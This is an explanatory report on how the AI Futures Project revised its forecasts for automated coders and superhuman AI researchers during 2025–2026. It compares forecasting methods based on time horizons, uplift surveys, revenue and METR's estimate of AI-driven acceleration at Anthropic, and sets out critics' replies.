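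### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project released its replacement model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), on the last day of 2025. It predicts full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old model did. The project attributes a significant part of the delay to smaller speedups before that point. It therefore conceded much of what the critics had said about the years before automated coding, but still held that progress might accelerate sharply afterwards as AI's research taste improved.

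The model also forecasts the automated coder instead of the superhuman coder. An automated coder does not need a superhuman coder's speed or number of copies, so the dates for the two are not comparable. Lifland had allowed 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate for cost and speed alone. If a forecaster's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and is now 2030 for the automated coder, the forecast has become slower.

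| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (artificial general intelligence) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (automated coder) | Early 2032 (automated coder) | New model with smaller speedups before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (automated coder) | Mid-2030 (automated coder) | Faster growth in time horizons, and the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 |
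| August 2026 | End of 2028 (superhuman AI researcher) | About 2030 (superhuman AI researcher) | Slightly earlier dates after new methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic |

The table's rows use different milestones, so the first change in the forecast was larger than it appears. Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast was for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, but by December 2025 he expected even the automated coder to arrive after 2028.

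Lifland's own median moved by about two years, less than the model's date did. With his settings, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he had added more than a year to that date in his own forecast because he suspected the model had mistakes he didn't know about. He wrote in August 2026 that he was glad he had.

The superhuman AI researcher in the last two rows also has a newer definition. It arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Since August, all the dates assume that companies move as fast as technically possible. Before that, the project's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for other delays, such as government action, but some authors had assumed they did not.

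### What changed by April 2026

In its April update, the AI Futures Project gave more weight to the recent, faster trend in time horizons. It switched to METR's newer set of tasks, on which horizons had grown faster, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

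These changes have a large effect. At the old pace, an AI ten doublings short of a three-year horizon would reach it in 55 months. Requiring only a one-year horizon removes 1.6 doublings, and the remaining 8.4 would take 34 months at four months each, almost two years less.

The shorter doubling time is based on measurements, but the shorter requirement is based on a judgement about how useful Opus 4.6 is. Developers have misjudged the usefulness of AI before, and in OpenAI's records from later in 2026, agents did much worse on real research tasks than METR's horizons suggest. If anything, that is a reason for a longer requirement.

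The project also mentioned the spread of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the project did, but the project gave their view little weight because many others expected it later.

### Grading the scenario's first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that the quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. In July they added that, with more data, the figure was "more like 75%". The August update gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and the method of averaging.

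The choice of average also mattered in February. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought averaging by category was the better indicator.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the takeoff to be somewhat later, before counting any help from AI, because they thought computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, but the superhuman coder, which the scenario puts in March 2027, would arrive around October.

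The grading is only a weak test of the claim that AI will soon automate research. Most of the early predictions are about things like benchmark scores, revenue and data centres, which a forecaster could get roughly right by extending existing trends. A critic who thinks AI does well on clean tasks and badly on messy ones would also have predicted higher benchmark scores. The scenario differs most from the critics' view in 2027, when it has AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. That process had hardly begun in 2025.

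Uplift is the prediction most relevant to the dispute, and the project's early estimate was that it had progressed at about 17% of the predicted pace. The August update attributes part of the shortfall to the project lowering its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. That revision makes the prediction harder to grade, but it also means that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than AI 2027 had assumed.

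### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

By August the project had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend accelerates, and the answer alone can change the forecast date a lot. The update adds two methods and gives the most weight to the one based on coding uplift.

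That method extrapolates the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, so one doubling of the gain takes uplift from 1.5 to 2. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

An uplift of 20 can be reasonable even for an AI that only has to match a company's existing engineers, because uplift measures what people and AI produce together. By the time AI can do the hardest coding tasks well enough to replace the company's engineers, it will probably do most other coding tasks much faster than they can.

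The date is sensitive to how much AI helps today. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two estimates and changes only the current uplift.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lower estimate from METR's second trial, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Higher estimate from the same trial | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
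| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

METR's figures are probably too low because some developers refused to take part, and the survey's are probably too high. Kokotajlo also took into account Greenblatt's estimate that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive.

The estimate of the doubling time relies more on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's longer trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he respected the judgement of Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

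Kokotajlo argues that employees who overstate their uplift do not distort the trend unless they overstate it more each time. That is true if they always exaggerate the gain (uplift minus 1) in the same proportion. It is not true if they exaggerate uplift itself, as the developers in METR's first trial did by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing both survey answers by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.7. The first is a slowdown, so there is no initial gain to double and the surveys cannot give a doubling time.

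Still, this method avoids several of the critics' objections. It measures uplift on a company's own work, with its vague requests and old code, and includes the time people spend checking and correcting the AI, so the forecaster does not have to guess how much harder real work is than a benchmark. But the method is still open to the objection that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and it assumes that the last, hardest parts of the job can be automated at the same rate as the earlier ones.

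The revenue method, which uses no surveys, links the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined measure of how well models do across benchmarks. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company will have when it gets an automated coder.

Customers pay for AI that helps with real work, so revenue partly avoids the objections about clean tasks and unreliable opinions. But it is a very indirect measure of coding ability. It also depends on prices, competition and how many chips the company uses to serve customers, and there is no obvious reason to link any particular revenue to replacing the company's engineers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and assumed it would be five-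 to sevenfold.

Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He chose his inputs before calculating the results, which makes the agreement somewhat better evidence. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the project admits that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

Lifland added time for two reasons. He still expected unknown mistakes, though fewer than in the first model. He also thought the model neglected data, because it assumes that companies' training data improves in proportion to their algorithms. If artificial data turns out to be a poor substitute for human work, progress will be slower. Here Lifland partly concedes the objection that research offers little training signal, though he adjusts his forecast for it by judgement and not within the model.

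Brendan Halstead, who joined the project after AI 2027, thought that weak judgement and honesty might hold back the automated coder more than limited technical skill. The uplift trend already includes any harm these weaknesses have done so far, but it would slow if judgement and honesty improved more slowly than coding and better coding could not make up for the gap. He reduced the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

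None of these methods measures how long AI will take to get from automated coding to choosing good experiments. The update makes the fastest takeoffs less likely because it now counts the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms have any effect. But after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI gains research taste. His new settings raise M, the strength of the feedback from better software to better taste, by about 16%. Halstead reported that, in a preliminary result from the same group, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. On the test that compared models with safety researchers' preferences, it scored close to chance.

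### The November update

On 10 November 2026, the project announced that the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, would probably begin in 2027 after all. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their most important evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier.

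METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The project calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Naam gives METR's estimate more exactly as 1.9, which leads to the same figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7.

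This is a 1.7-fold speedup of progress, which the project considers much more important than staff who are 1.7 times as productive. As the earlier example of an uplift of 2 shows, more productive researchers may speed up progress only for a while, and they also have to wait for experiments. In August, the estimated chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings.

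The project says this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but that lead depends on how one converts the scenario's numbers. Under AI 2027's original rule, in which algorithms make up half of progress, a speedup of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4. The scenario would pass that multiplier in the second half of 2026, so Anthropic is about on schedule by this rule. The project probably gets a lead because its newer model predicts less progress from the same uplift.

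The update then forecasts the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
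| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which software improvements feed on themselves | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The six methods agree fairly well, but most of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself, so they are far from independent. The method that relies on employees' reports gives the latest date, even though the project thinks such reports may be too optimistic. The project also thinks uplift may grow faster than this method assumes.

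The earliest date is the least convincing. The project ran its model with many combinations of settings and kept the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November. Such runs were rare, possibly because the model leaves something out. If so, the surviving settings only compensate for the missing part, and their predictions for later dates could be badly wrong. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That fits P-Zero's preliminary result but not the poor decisions of the agents that worked on TabPFN. When the project also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. The project investigated why its model had been wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion.

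### Replies to the update

The 1.7 estimate also has weaknesses. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR measured Anthropic's pace by scores on well-specified tests. Critics expect AI to improve fastest on such tasks, so progress on messy work may have sped up less. The estimate does avoid the problem of employees misjudging their own speed, because it starts from how good the models are.

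The share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI is much less certain. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If AI accounted for half of it instead of 80%, the speedup due to AI would be about 1.45. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check which figure is closer. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

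OpenAI then published richer data. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, although many of its employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If AI assistance were enough to double the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a clearer effect at OpenAI, where researchers use it so heavily. Anthropic may use its models better, or its acceleration may be due more to other causes than METR guessed.

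Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. Even some readers who take fast progress seriously thought the project had changed its forecast too much. In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down. He also asks why it took METR's report to change so many minds, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months.
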